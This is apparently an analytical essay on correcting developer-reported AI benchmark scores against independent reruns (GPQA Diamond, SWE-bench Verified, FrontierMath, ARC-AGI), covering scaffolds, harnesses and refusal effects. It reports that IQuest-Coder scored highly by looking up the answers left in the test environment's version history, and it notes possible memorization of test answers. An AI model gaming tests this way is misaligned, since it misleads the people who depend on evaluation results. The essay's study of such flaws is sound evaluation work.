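| Claude Opus 4 | +3.6 | +10.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +3.9 | +6.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.4 | +5.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +1.0 | +4.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.3 | +4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.1 | +1.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The correction helps once and does harm five times. The average miss is 4.0 points with it and 1.9 without.

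Most of the added error comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose 10-point offset stays in Anthropic's average long after later offsets have fallen. Without that model, Anthropic's series gives four predictions, and the average miss is 1.7 points with or without the correction. Using only the most recent offset lowers the average miss to 1.0 points. This rule might be sensible because the previous model probably shares more of its setup with the new one than earlier models do. But it is easy to find a rule that fits four predictions after seeing the results, and this one would have failed badly on Claude Opus 4, when the most recent offset was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10 points.

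### The same test with Vals AI's reruns

Vals AI's reruns are a second series, with more OpenAI models and some newer ones. The starting offsets are +0.1 for GPT-5, +0.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and +4.6 for Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 76.3% in Vals AI's run with thinking. As before, the reported scores for the newest models are second-hand, and the thinking settings may not match.

| Model | Actual offset | Average of earlier offsets | Miss with correction | Miss without |
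|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +1.5 | +0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.5 | +0.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.2 | +1.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.7 | +4.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.1 | +3.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 |

The correction does better here. It helps in four of seven cases and reduces the average miss from 1.8 points to 1.6. However, the whole gain comes from Claude Opus 4.7. Without that model, the correction raises the average miss from 1.4 points to 1.7.

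Correcting each model by the average of all earlier offsets in the series, from any of the three companies, gives an average miss of 1.3 points, which is lower than with the developer's own offsets. Seven predictions can't settle the matter, but they fit a simpler explanation, which is that developers in general report scores slightly above Vals AI's, and a developer's few earlier models add little to the correction.

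A short calculation shows why doing nothing is hard to beat. Suppose a developer's offsets vary around a fixed average μ with standard deviation s, and one estimates μ from n anchor models. The expected squared misses on the next model are:

without correction: μ² + s²

with correction: s² + s²/n

The correction therefore helps on average only when the size of μ exceeds s/√n. Google's three offsets against Vals AI average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the threshold is 1.9/√3 = 1.1 and the correction is more likely to add error than remove it. Anthropic's three offsets have a standard deviation of 1.5 and average 3.5 points, well above the threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's four average 0.8 points, also above their threshold of 0.3, but the correction would gain less than a point.

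Anthropic's offsets against Vals AI are the best case for the method in this material. If they arise because Vals AI allows Claude models less thinking than Anthropic does, they could carry over to later models as long as both keep their settings. They would not carry over to another evaluator. For Claude Opus 4.6, the offset against Epoch AI is only 0.3. The formula also assumes that μ stays fixed, but Anthropic's offsets against Epoch AI clearly changed.

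### Why offsets drift

One likely reason is that newer models depend less on the wording of the prompt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's public test software gives models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 a short system prompt and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a long one, but gives reasoning models none. With Epoch AI's empty system prompt, an older model might therefore have lost points that a newer one would keep.

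Anthropic's Claude 4 models allow a rough check, because Anthropic published their scores both with and without thinking. Without thinking, Opus 4 scored 74.9% and Sonnet 4 scored 70.0%. If Epoch AI's lowest scores for these models, 69% and 67%, are also without thinking, the offsets are +5.9 and +3.0. Both are smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10 points, so thinking doesn't explain all of the fall in offset. Opus 4's offset is lower still with thinking, at +3.6, which is consistent with reasoning making the prompt less important. But rounding and chance could account for much of that 2.3-point difference.

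Developers also change their settings. Anthropic's announcements give the higher of a model's scores with and without thinking, so the reported score can come from a different mode from one release to the next while the evaluator's setup stays the same. The thinking limit may matter too. Epoch AI lists scores of 76%, 78% and 79% for Claude Sonnet 4 in addition to the lowest one, and at least some of its runs of Opus 4.1 used a limit of 32,000 tokens, half of Anthropic's. The offsets of nearly four points for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 may mostly come from that lower limit, in which case they would shrink if Epoch AI raised it.

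Changes in the number of runs are less serious. The essay on the evaluations ecosystem, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, gives the mundane example of a team that plans ten runs, has three fail shortly before launch, and publishes an average of five instead of starting again. Averaging fewer runs makes the score noisier but doesn't bias it, unless the team chooses which runs to keep after seeing the results.

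Some of the fall from 10 points to under four could be due to a change at the evaluator. Epoch AI rebuilt its hub in February 2025, after its first results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and before the release of any other model in the table. The rebuild can't explain all of the change since then, because Vals AI's reruns also show Anthropic's offset falling, from 4.6 points for Opus 4.1 to 1.7 for Opus 4.6.

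Epoch AI accesses OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions interface, and OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface. If Epoch AI switched to Responses, OpenAI's offsets on some tests could fall even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

Rising scores leave less room for an offset, but this ceiling effect is too small to explain the decline in Anthropic's offset. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 45% of the questions wrong in Epoch AI's rerun and 35% wrong in Anthropic's own run, or 22% fewer errors. If Anthropic's setup had kept removing 22% of the errors, the offset would have been 4.0 points instead of 1.4 for Sonnet 4.5, 3.1 instead of 1.0 for Opus 4.5, and 2.0 instead of 0.3 for Opus 4.6. Against Vals AI, the decline did not continue, and Anthropic's offset rose again to 4.1 points with Opus 4.7, the next model in that series.

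## SWE-bench Verified: different agent software on each side

SWE-bench Verified tests models as agents that repair real software. The developer and the outside evaluator each have to choose a scaffold, the agent software that runs the model, and they often choose different ones. Two setups can differ less on GPQA Diamond, where a model only has to write an answer.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. The harness then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

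Most of the repairs are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that human annotators estimated an experienced engineer would fix 39% of the issues in less than 15 minutes and another 52% in 15 minutes to an hour.

Even for a small repair, a language model needs tools to find the right file, edit it and check the result. SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time, checks its edits for errors and provides a special search command. A simpler version, mini-SWE-agent, provides little more than a command line. Other scaffolds have the model write several solutions and then pick one. A score on this test therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

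### How much the scaffold contributes

Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these effects in percentage points and describes a chart in which the two models score between about 55% and 72% on three scaffolds. Chance can't explain effects that large, because a single run has a binomial standard error of about 1.9 points for a model that solves 75% of 500 issues, and the variation between runs is smaller than that.

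DeepSeek reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 57.6% for the May 2025 version of R1, using a scaffold called Agentless. Brand and Denain give 33% for the same model with the tools Epoch AI then used, an offset of 24.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's offset for R1 was −0.2. Part of the SWE-bench Verified gap may come from Epoch AI's setup, because some models in its runs often failed to call the tools correctly, and each such failure left the issue unsolved.

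Claude 3.7 Sonnet's offset depends on which outside run you use. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, lists the model at 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% with SWE-agent and some extra tools, and 63.7% with Anthropic's own scaffold. The offset is therefore 10.9 points against mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 against SWE-agent. According to the survey, reasoning settings and retry limits don't always match across its sources, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

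*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI, estimates how much a poor setup could lower a high score. It starts from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 25 trials, and applies nine successive downgrades to the configuration, ending at 9.9%. The audit presents this as an illustration. The steps come from public results for different models, and at least one is interpolated.

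The right scaffold depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, so no single choice removes the problem. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and a leading product such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Tuning the scaffold separately for each model risks optimising it for the test.

### Unequal gains within one developer

Subtracting a developer's usual offset works only if the gain from its scaffold is about the same for every model:

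gain of model m = score of m with the developer's scaffold − score of m with the evaluator's scaffold

Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from February 2026 for several models on the same scaffolds, which allows a rough test of this condition. The last column below is calculated by subtraction.

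| Model | Developer | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 78.2 | 77.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 76.0 | 68.4 | +7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 74.8 | 70.4 | +4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 74.2 | 70.4 | +3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 73.2 | 70.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Alibaba | 70.6 | 71.1 | −0.5 |

Suppose that Anthropic always used SWE-agent and an outside evaluator always used mini-SWE-agent. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months before Claude Opus 4.5, as the anchor would have given an offset of 7.6 points. Subtracting that from Opus 4.5's uncorrected 78.2% would give 70.6%, which is 7.2 points below the evaluator's actual 77.8%. The uncorrected score is 0.4 points above the evaluator's.

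Chance could explain some of the difference between the two Claude models, but probably not all of it. Sonnet 4.5 scores 74.6% with OpenHands, a third scaffold, so its low score with mini-SWE-agent seems specific to that scaffold.

More anchors would not solve this. The six gains average 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 2.9, so even a prediction based on the exact average would typically miss the next model's gain by about three points. Adjusting for model strength doesn't look promising either. In this table, the weakest model on SWE-agent gains nothing and the second strongest gains the most, although Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

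### Missing problems and programming interfaces

The two sides may also use different sets of issues. Each issue needs a working copy of an old software project, and some of these copies are hard to run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 issues, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the same number for GPT-5. Epoch AI itself uses 484. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but got the other 11 running for later releases.

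OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), or about 357 of the 477 issues. On the full set, the score would be between 71.5%, if the model failed all 23 missing issues, and 76.1%, if it solved them all. It would stay about the same if the missing issues were about as hard as the rest. Epoch AI calculated that its own 16 exclusions would lower GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

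How the developer counts the missing issues matters more. Brand and Denain list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3% without custom scaffolding, compared with the survey's 63.7%. Roughly 311 solved issues would give 62.3% out of 500 and 63.7% out of 489, so the 1.4-point difference could come from whether the eleven missing issues are counted as failures or left out.

OpenAI's gain of up to 3% from its newer API is similar in size. These effects are much smaller than the scaffold's, but any of them could exceed a typical offset on GPQA Diamond.

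### Epoch AI's new setup

An offset can change when the evaluator improves its setup, even if the developer's setup stays the same. Epoch AI's 2025 runs used the Inspect library with tools from SWE-agent. According to its SWE-bench Verified page, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its setup on 12 February 2026, with a new scaffold, new environments and new token limits. It then reran key models and found that they performed significantly better. Its default chart now leaves out all earlier scores.

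The new scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the result and gets a reminder of how many tokens it has left. The model can use a command line, a file editor in the style of Anthropic's and a patch tool in the style of OpenAI's. It has no network access. It can read and write up to two million tokens, plus 20 million cached tokens, and Epoch AI reports that models rarely reach either limit.

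Epoch AI chose the editing tools because they belong to the two leading interfaces for coding models and other developers often adopt them. The choice may favour Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so their offsets could have shrunk more than those of other companies' models.

A day later Epoch AI added results from Claude Code and from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This may be the most useful change for calibration, because it lets readers compare a developer's score with a rerun on that developer's own product.

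METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) makes a before-and-after comparison possible for GPT-5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three of the twelve projects to review code that models had written in Epoch AI's 2025 runs. The maintainers reviewed every solution that had passed the tests on a sample of 95 issues. GPT-5 had 61 passing solutions, so it must have scored about 64% on the sample. METR checked that pass rates on these issues are close to those on the full benchmark, but with only 95 issues, the estimate for the full benchmark could still be off by about nine points in either direction.

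Epoch AI's *GPT-5* now lists the model at 74%. A rerun Vals AI published in August 2025 falls between the two. All three offsets below start from the same reported score of 74.9%.

| Rerun of GPT-5 | Score | OpenAI's offset |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 runs (estimate) | about 64 | about +11 |
| Vals AI, August 2025 | 68.8 | +6.1 |
| Epoch AI, current page | 74 | +0.9 |

OpenAI's offset against Epoch AI fell from about 11 points to about one, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's reported score stayed the same. The estimate for the older runs is rough, but the direction of the change fits Epoch AI's own account. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the model's result "unimpressive" in August 2025 because Epoch AI's older score put it below Claude Opus 4.1, and thought this might help Claude Code stay dominant.

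The current page doesn't name the scaffold used for the 74% score. If it was Codex, some of the change comes from switching to OpenAI's own product, not from improving Epoch AI's standard loop.

### Offsets after the change

Five models have both a recent Epoch AI score and a reported score. For the Claude and Gemini models, Epoch AI lists the reruns and There's An AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the reported scores. Both figures for GPT-5.1 come from gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post about the upgrade, and are less certain. There's An AI For That gives OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 as 74.9%, which would lower the offset to 6.9 points, but GPT-5 has the same score, so the site may have mixed up the two models.

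| Model | Reported | Epoch AI's rerun | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 74 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 68 | +8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 73 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 77 | +3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 | +1.8 |

All five offsets are positive, averaging 3.6 points. That is several times the average in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison, which is consistent with models usually scoring higher with their developers' scaffolds than with a general one.

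The table lets us test one model's offset on the next model in two cases. Subtracting GPT-5's offset from GPT-5.1's reported score gives 75.4%, which reduces the error against the independent rerun from 8.3 points to 7.4. Subtracting Claude Opus 4.5's offset from Opus 4.6's reported score gives 76.9%, which increases the error from 1.8 points to 2.1.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 scored 1.4 points higher than GPT-5, but in Epoch AI's reruns it scored six points lower. GPT-5.1 may perform worse than GPT-5 in a plain agent loop, or the two reruns may have used different scaffolds or levels of reasoning effort.

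The old offset of about 11 points would have predicted GPT-5.1's new score better than the current one does, missing by only about two points. This is a coincidence, because the old offset comes from a setup that Epoch AI no longer uses. To avoid being misled by such coincidences, an analyst needs to record the version of the evaluator's setup with every offset and keep pairs from before and after February 2026 separate.

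Some upgrades have a smaller effect. The official SWE-bench leaderboard moved from version 1.17.2 of mini-SWE-agent to version 2.0.0 around the same time. According to Tabbit, a website that copied the leaderboard's entries, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort scored 71.8% on the old version and 72.8% on the new one. That one-point difference could be chance. GPT-5.2 without the "high" label scored 69.0% on the leaderboard, which suggests that the effort setting mattered more than the upgrade.

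### IQuest-Coder and one-off faults

Some offsets come from mistakes that can be fixed once somebody notices them. IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench at release. According to The Decoder, a programmer known as Xeophon then discovered that the test environment contained each project's complete version history, including the later fix that the model was supposed to write. The model looked up the fix instead of solving the problem.

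The reported score was too high, and an outside evaluator with a clean environment would have found a positive offset. Epoch AI's setup, for instance, deletes all history from after the issue. But that offset would not apply to the developer's next model if the developer fixed the environment first.

Averaging makes such a fault worse. Suppose a developer has three anchor models, each with a normal offset of two points, and a leak adds ten points to one model's reported score. The average offset becomes (2 + 2 + 12) / 3 = 5.3 points, so the adjustment lowers the next model's score by 3.3 points too many, even if that model was tested in a clean environment. The analyst should drop the faulty pair, or replace the reported score if the developer publishes a corrected one.

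Faults on the evaluator's side need the same treatment. If a model fails issues because it can't call an outdated tool, the offset measures a fault that the evaluator may later fix. A large offset with no known cause is harder to handle, because it might come from a fault or from a real difference between scaffolds. Reading the logs of individual runs is often the only way to tell which. Dropping every large offset would make offsets look more stable than they are.

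### The test loses its standing

By early 2026, the best reported scores had reached about 81%, and OpenAI investigated why progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its review of 138 issues that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the issues. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct repair with any other name fails.

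That comes to 82 faulty issues, or 16% of the test. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% in 2025. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original repairs or issue texts from memory, which means their training data had included this material. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

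Solutions can also pass the tests without being good enough for maintainers to accept. The maintainers in METR's study would have accepted only about half of the solutions that passed, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers rejected the original human repairs.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Vals AI has archived it. Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty puts Claude Opus 5 at about 97% overall, but an honest solver could have scored at most about 84% if the 82 faulty issues were impossible. Newer models may be guessing what the hidden tests require, or they may have memorized the answers.

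These flaws affect the offset less than the scores, because the developer and the outside evaluator give the same model the same faulty tests, and most of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Memorization might even make the offset smaller, because a model that remembers a repair depends less on a good scaffold to find it. In that case, offsets measured on newer models would be too small for older ones.

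A more practical problem is the shortage of new pairs. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, Anthropic still publishes a SWE-bench Verified score on the day it releases a model, but other laboratories largely do not. An OpenAI offset from 2025 therefore can no longer be tested on new releases, and there are hardly any new OpenAI scores to correct.

Anthropic's newest scores lie far outside the range of the anchors. *Vibe Coding* lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. Subtracting 2.9 points, the average gap for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, gives a predicted Epoch AI score of about 92%. The highest score Epoch AI lists for any model is 83%, so there is no evidence of how its setup behaves at that level.

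The old offsets don't carry over to SWE-bench Pro either. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and switching the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares scores from a common scaffold with reported scores. The gaps differ widely among GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" and "nano" versions, although all three models come from OpenAI.

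Offsets from a retired benchmark are still somewhat useful for studying past progress. For example, a researcher could use them to adjust scores reported in 2025, if the anchors come from the same period and the same version of the evaluator's setup.

### Developers' runs of rivals' models

Developers could supply some of the missing anchors, because their release tables often include competitors' models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a table from Anthropic reportedly gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, while Artificial Analysis reportedly measured 60%. How to interpret the 2.1-point gap depends on who produced the 57.9%, which is unconfirmed.

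If Anthropic copied the figure from OpenAI, it is an ordinary reported score, and OpenAI's offset is −2.1 points. If Anthropic ran the test itself, the figure is a competitor's rerun and can't be used to estimate OpenAI's offset. In that case, the model scored 2.1 points lower with Anthropic's setup than with Artificial Analysis's. Copying is common, as Türkoğlu's sample of technical reports showed.

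Real reruns of rivals would be valuable because they can reveal a developer's usual way of testing before anyone outside has access to its new model. Suppose that a developer tests its own new model and five older rivals with the same scaffold, and that an outside evaluator has already tested those five. The five differences estimate how the developer's setup compares with the evaluator's:

setup difference = average of (developer's score for a rival − outside score for that rival)

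Subtracting this difference from the new model's reported score gives a corrected score, even for a company with no anchor models of its own.

The estimate is likely to be too low for the developer's own model. A company knows the best settings for its own models, may have trained them on its own scaffold, and has little reason to spend weeks tuning its setup for a competitor's. If its setup lowered rivals' scores by two points and raised its own model's score by two, the correction would go in the wrong direction, and its table would overstate its lead by four points. Comparing the developer's scores with outside reruns for both its own models and its rivals' would reveal such a bias, but only after an outside group had tested the new model too.

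## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: reruns of a different system

A large gap between a reported score and an outside score may come from a difference in the models tested rather than the developer's way of testing. The two sides may have run different models that share a name, or the outsider may only have access to a version that refuses some questions. Anyone who treats such a gap as the developer's offset will miscorrect its other scores.

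### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known example is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024, four months before releasing it, OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark whose typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Other models managed about 2% at the time. Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%, about 15 points below OpenAI's claim. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates Epoch AI's result to 18 April 2025.

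Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible causes of the difference in scores: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, let the model do more computation while answering, or tested it on different problems. A fourth possible cause is that the released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI tested.

The different problem sets can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI used an edition with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290 but left out ten public problems. o3 solved about 45 problems in OpenAI's test and 29 in Epoch AI's. Suppose the later edition kept all the old problems, all 29 of Epoch AI's successes were among them, and the ten omitted problems were also old ones that o3 would have solved. o3 would then have solved 39 of the 180 old problems, or 22%, which is still below the 25% in OpenAI's test. Even that would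 require o3 to have failed every newer problem, which is very unlikely.

There is better evidence that computation contributed to the gap. BusinessGhana, a news site, quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". It also reports that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. The offset from that figure is about zero instead of 15 points. If the lower figure came from a run with less computation, as seems likely, computation alone could explain the gap. But the match could also be a coincidence, since the problems and probably the models were different.

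Epoch AI's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit on FrontierMath tenfold, to one million tokens, because models were increasingly running out, so o3 presumably had about 100,000 in April.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much its scaffold contributed, but the effect could be as large as on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini also scored higher in OpenAI's test than in Epoch AI's. The blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's figure as 32% and quotes Epoch AI, which lists the same three possible causes and concedes that it lacks "full insight into their methods".

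OpenAI also had unusual access to the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. This access has led to suspicion, but the offset is a poor way to investigate it, because a model that had learned from the solutions would score higher in both OpenAI's run and the independent rerun. Comparing the model's score on the 50 held-out questions with its score on the other 250 would be more informative.

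### The released o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Evidence that the released o3 was a different model comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 consists of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize ran its own tests of o3 before and after the release, so these scores don't depend on OpenAI's harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the preview results, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the results for the released model. All the results are for a set of 100 unpublished tasks.

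| Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7 |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5 |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41 |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53 |
| Released, April 2025 | High effort | No valid score |

The two preview runs used the same model, but the second used about 172 times as much computation as the first and scored 11.8 points higher. The released model at medium effort scored 22.7 points below even the lower-compute preview run.

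Missing answers don't explain that drop. At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still almost 16 points below the preview.

At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That is about 30 correct answers, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left this run off its leaderboard because the tasks that came back first were the ones o3 was most likely to solve. Comparing the 82% with a preview score would show hardly any gap, but only because the hard tasks were missing.

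OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model differs from the preview. The released model accepts images, has less compute available and is tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks, but told ARC Prize that it had not directly trained the released model on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize never tested a preview without that training, so the training's effect on the score is unknown.

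OpenAI claimed a score of over 25% on FrontierMath in the same month as the preview, so the score very probably describes a model that was never released to the public. Epoch AI's 10% is a fair measurement of the released o3. The two scores could both be correct despite the 15-point gap.

### What a 15-point correction would do to GPT-5

Suppose an analyst took those 15 points as OpenAI's usual offset and applied them to GPT-5's reported score on GPQA Diamond:

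85.7 − 15 = 70.7

Epoch AI measured 84.5%, so the corrected score would be off by 13.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the uncorrected score. The correction would also put GPT-5 below DeepSeek R1, which scored 71.7% in Epoch AI's rerun.

The correction fails because the causes of the o3 gap don't apply to GPT-5. OpenAI's test and the independent rerun used the same questions and no scaffold, and there is no sign that OpenAI tested a stronger version than it released.

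A proportional correction predicts GPT-5's rerun score much better than subtracting 15 points, but still slightly worse than making no correction. It is arguably fairer, because 15 points is a lot on a test where the score is 10%. OpenAI's figure for o3 implies about 17% fewer errors than Epoch AI's (75% wrong instead of 90%). If the same were true of OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5, a rerun would score 82.8%, which misses the actual rerun score by 1.7 points. The smaller miss doesn't make the o3 pair relevant to GPT-5.

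### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

A newer case separates the effect of the harness from that of the model much more clearly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model.

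ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing context, the material a model can draw on at each step. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context limit.

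ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort. The gaps are simple subtractions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

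The headline scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, a difference of 37.2 points. The evaluator, model and games were the same, so the harness accounts for nearly all of that difference. The two scores come from different effort levels, but with both at maximum effort the gap is still 35.9 points.

Unlike with o3, the higher score didn't require more computation. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,000 and the Standard run about $26,000. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every turn.

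OpenAI had made this argument before Astra's launch in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that its settings are the fairer test because its products use them.

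ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models across companies, because every model gets the same interface. It treats the Provider Adapter score as a separate measure of how well a model does with its own developer's tools, and it plans to publish both. I think this is the right approach, since neither harness is a mistake.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%, using OpenAI's own harness settings, according to a footnote. The post's table compares this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI, meaning AI that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

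The same table would mislead anyone calibrating OpenAI's scores. Sol's reported score matches the Standard result, so a correction based on Sol's offset would be zero and would leave Astra's 99.9% unchanged. OpenAI's July experiment is a much better guide. In that experiment, the harness effect on Sol was 25 points. Subtracting 25 points from Astra's 98.6% at maximum effort gives 73.6%, which reduces the error from 35.9 points to 10.9.

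This works fairly well because the analyst knows what changed between the two setups and has a measurement of its effect, but it is still rough. Sol's 25 points come from the public games, and the table for Astra shows that the effect can more than double depending on the effort setting. The effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

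### Models that refuse the questions

Tests of dangerous capabilities add another difficulty, because developers often run them on a version the public can't use. OpenAI ran its main cybersecurity tests on Astra without the production safeguards. The public version refuses the more advanced cyber tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features.

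In a safety update before the launch, OpenAI described several layers of restrictions, which included training the model to refuse, running separate classifiers that look for misuse, and detecting abuse afterwards. An outsider who repeats a cyber test on the public model therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. Some failures may result from false alarms, since OpenAI warned that the safeguards could flag legitimate work.

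If the outsider marks refusals as wrong, and the two versions do equally well on everything else, the extra offset is:

offset from refusals = share of questions refused × unrestricted model's accuracy on those questions

Suppose the public version refuses half the questions and the unrestricted version would get 80% of those right. The offset is then 0.5 × 80 = 40 points, even if both sides use identical prompts and grading. The offset would grow if the developer tightened its safeguards or the underlying model improved, so there is little reason to expect the same offset in the next release.

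OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much scores depend on how refusals are counted. For four biology tests, OpenAI reports a raw score and an adjusted score. The adjusted score is a cautious upper bound because it counts every refusal as a success. The middle column below is calculated from those two scores, assuming the raw score counts refusals as failures.

| Biology test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
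|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 |

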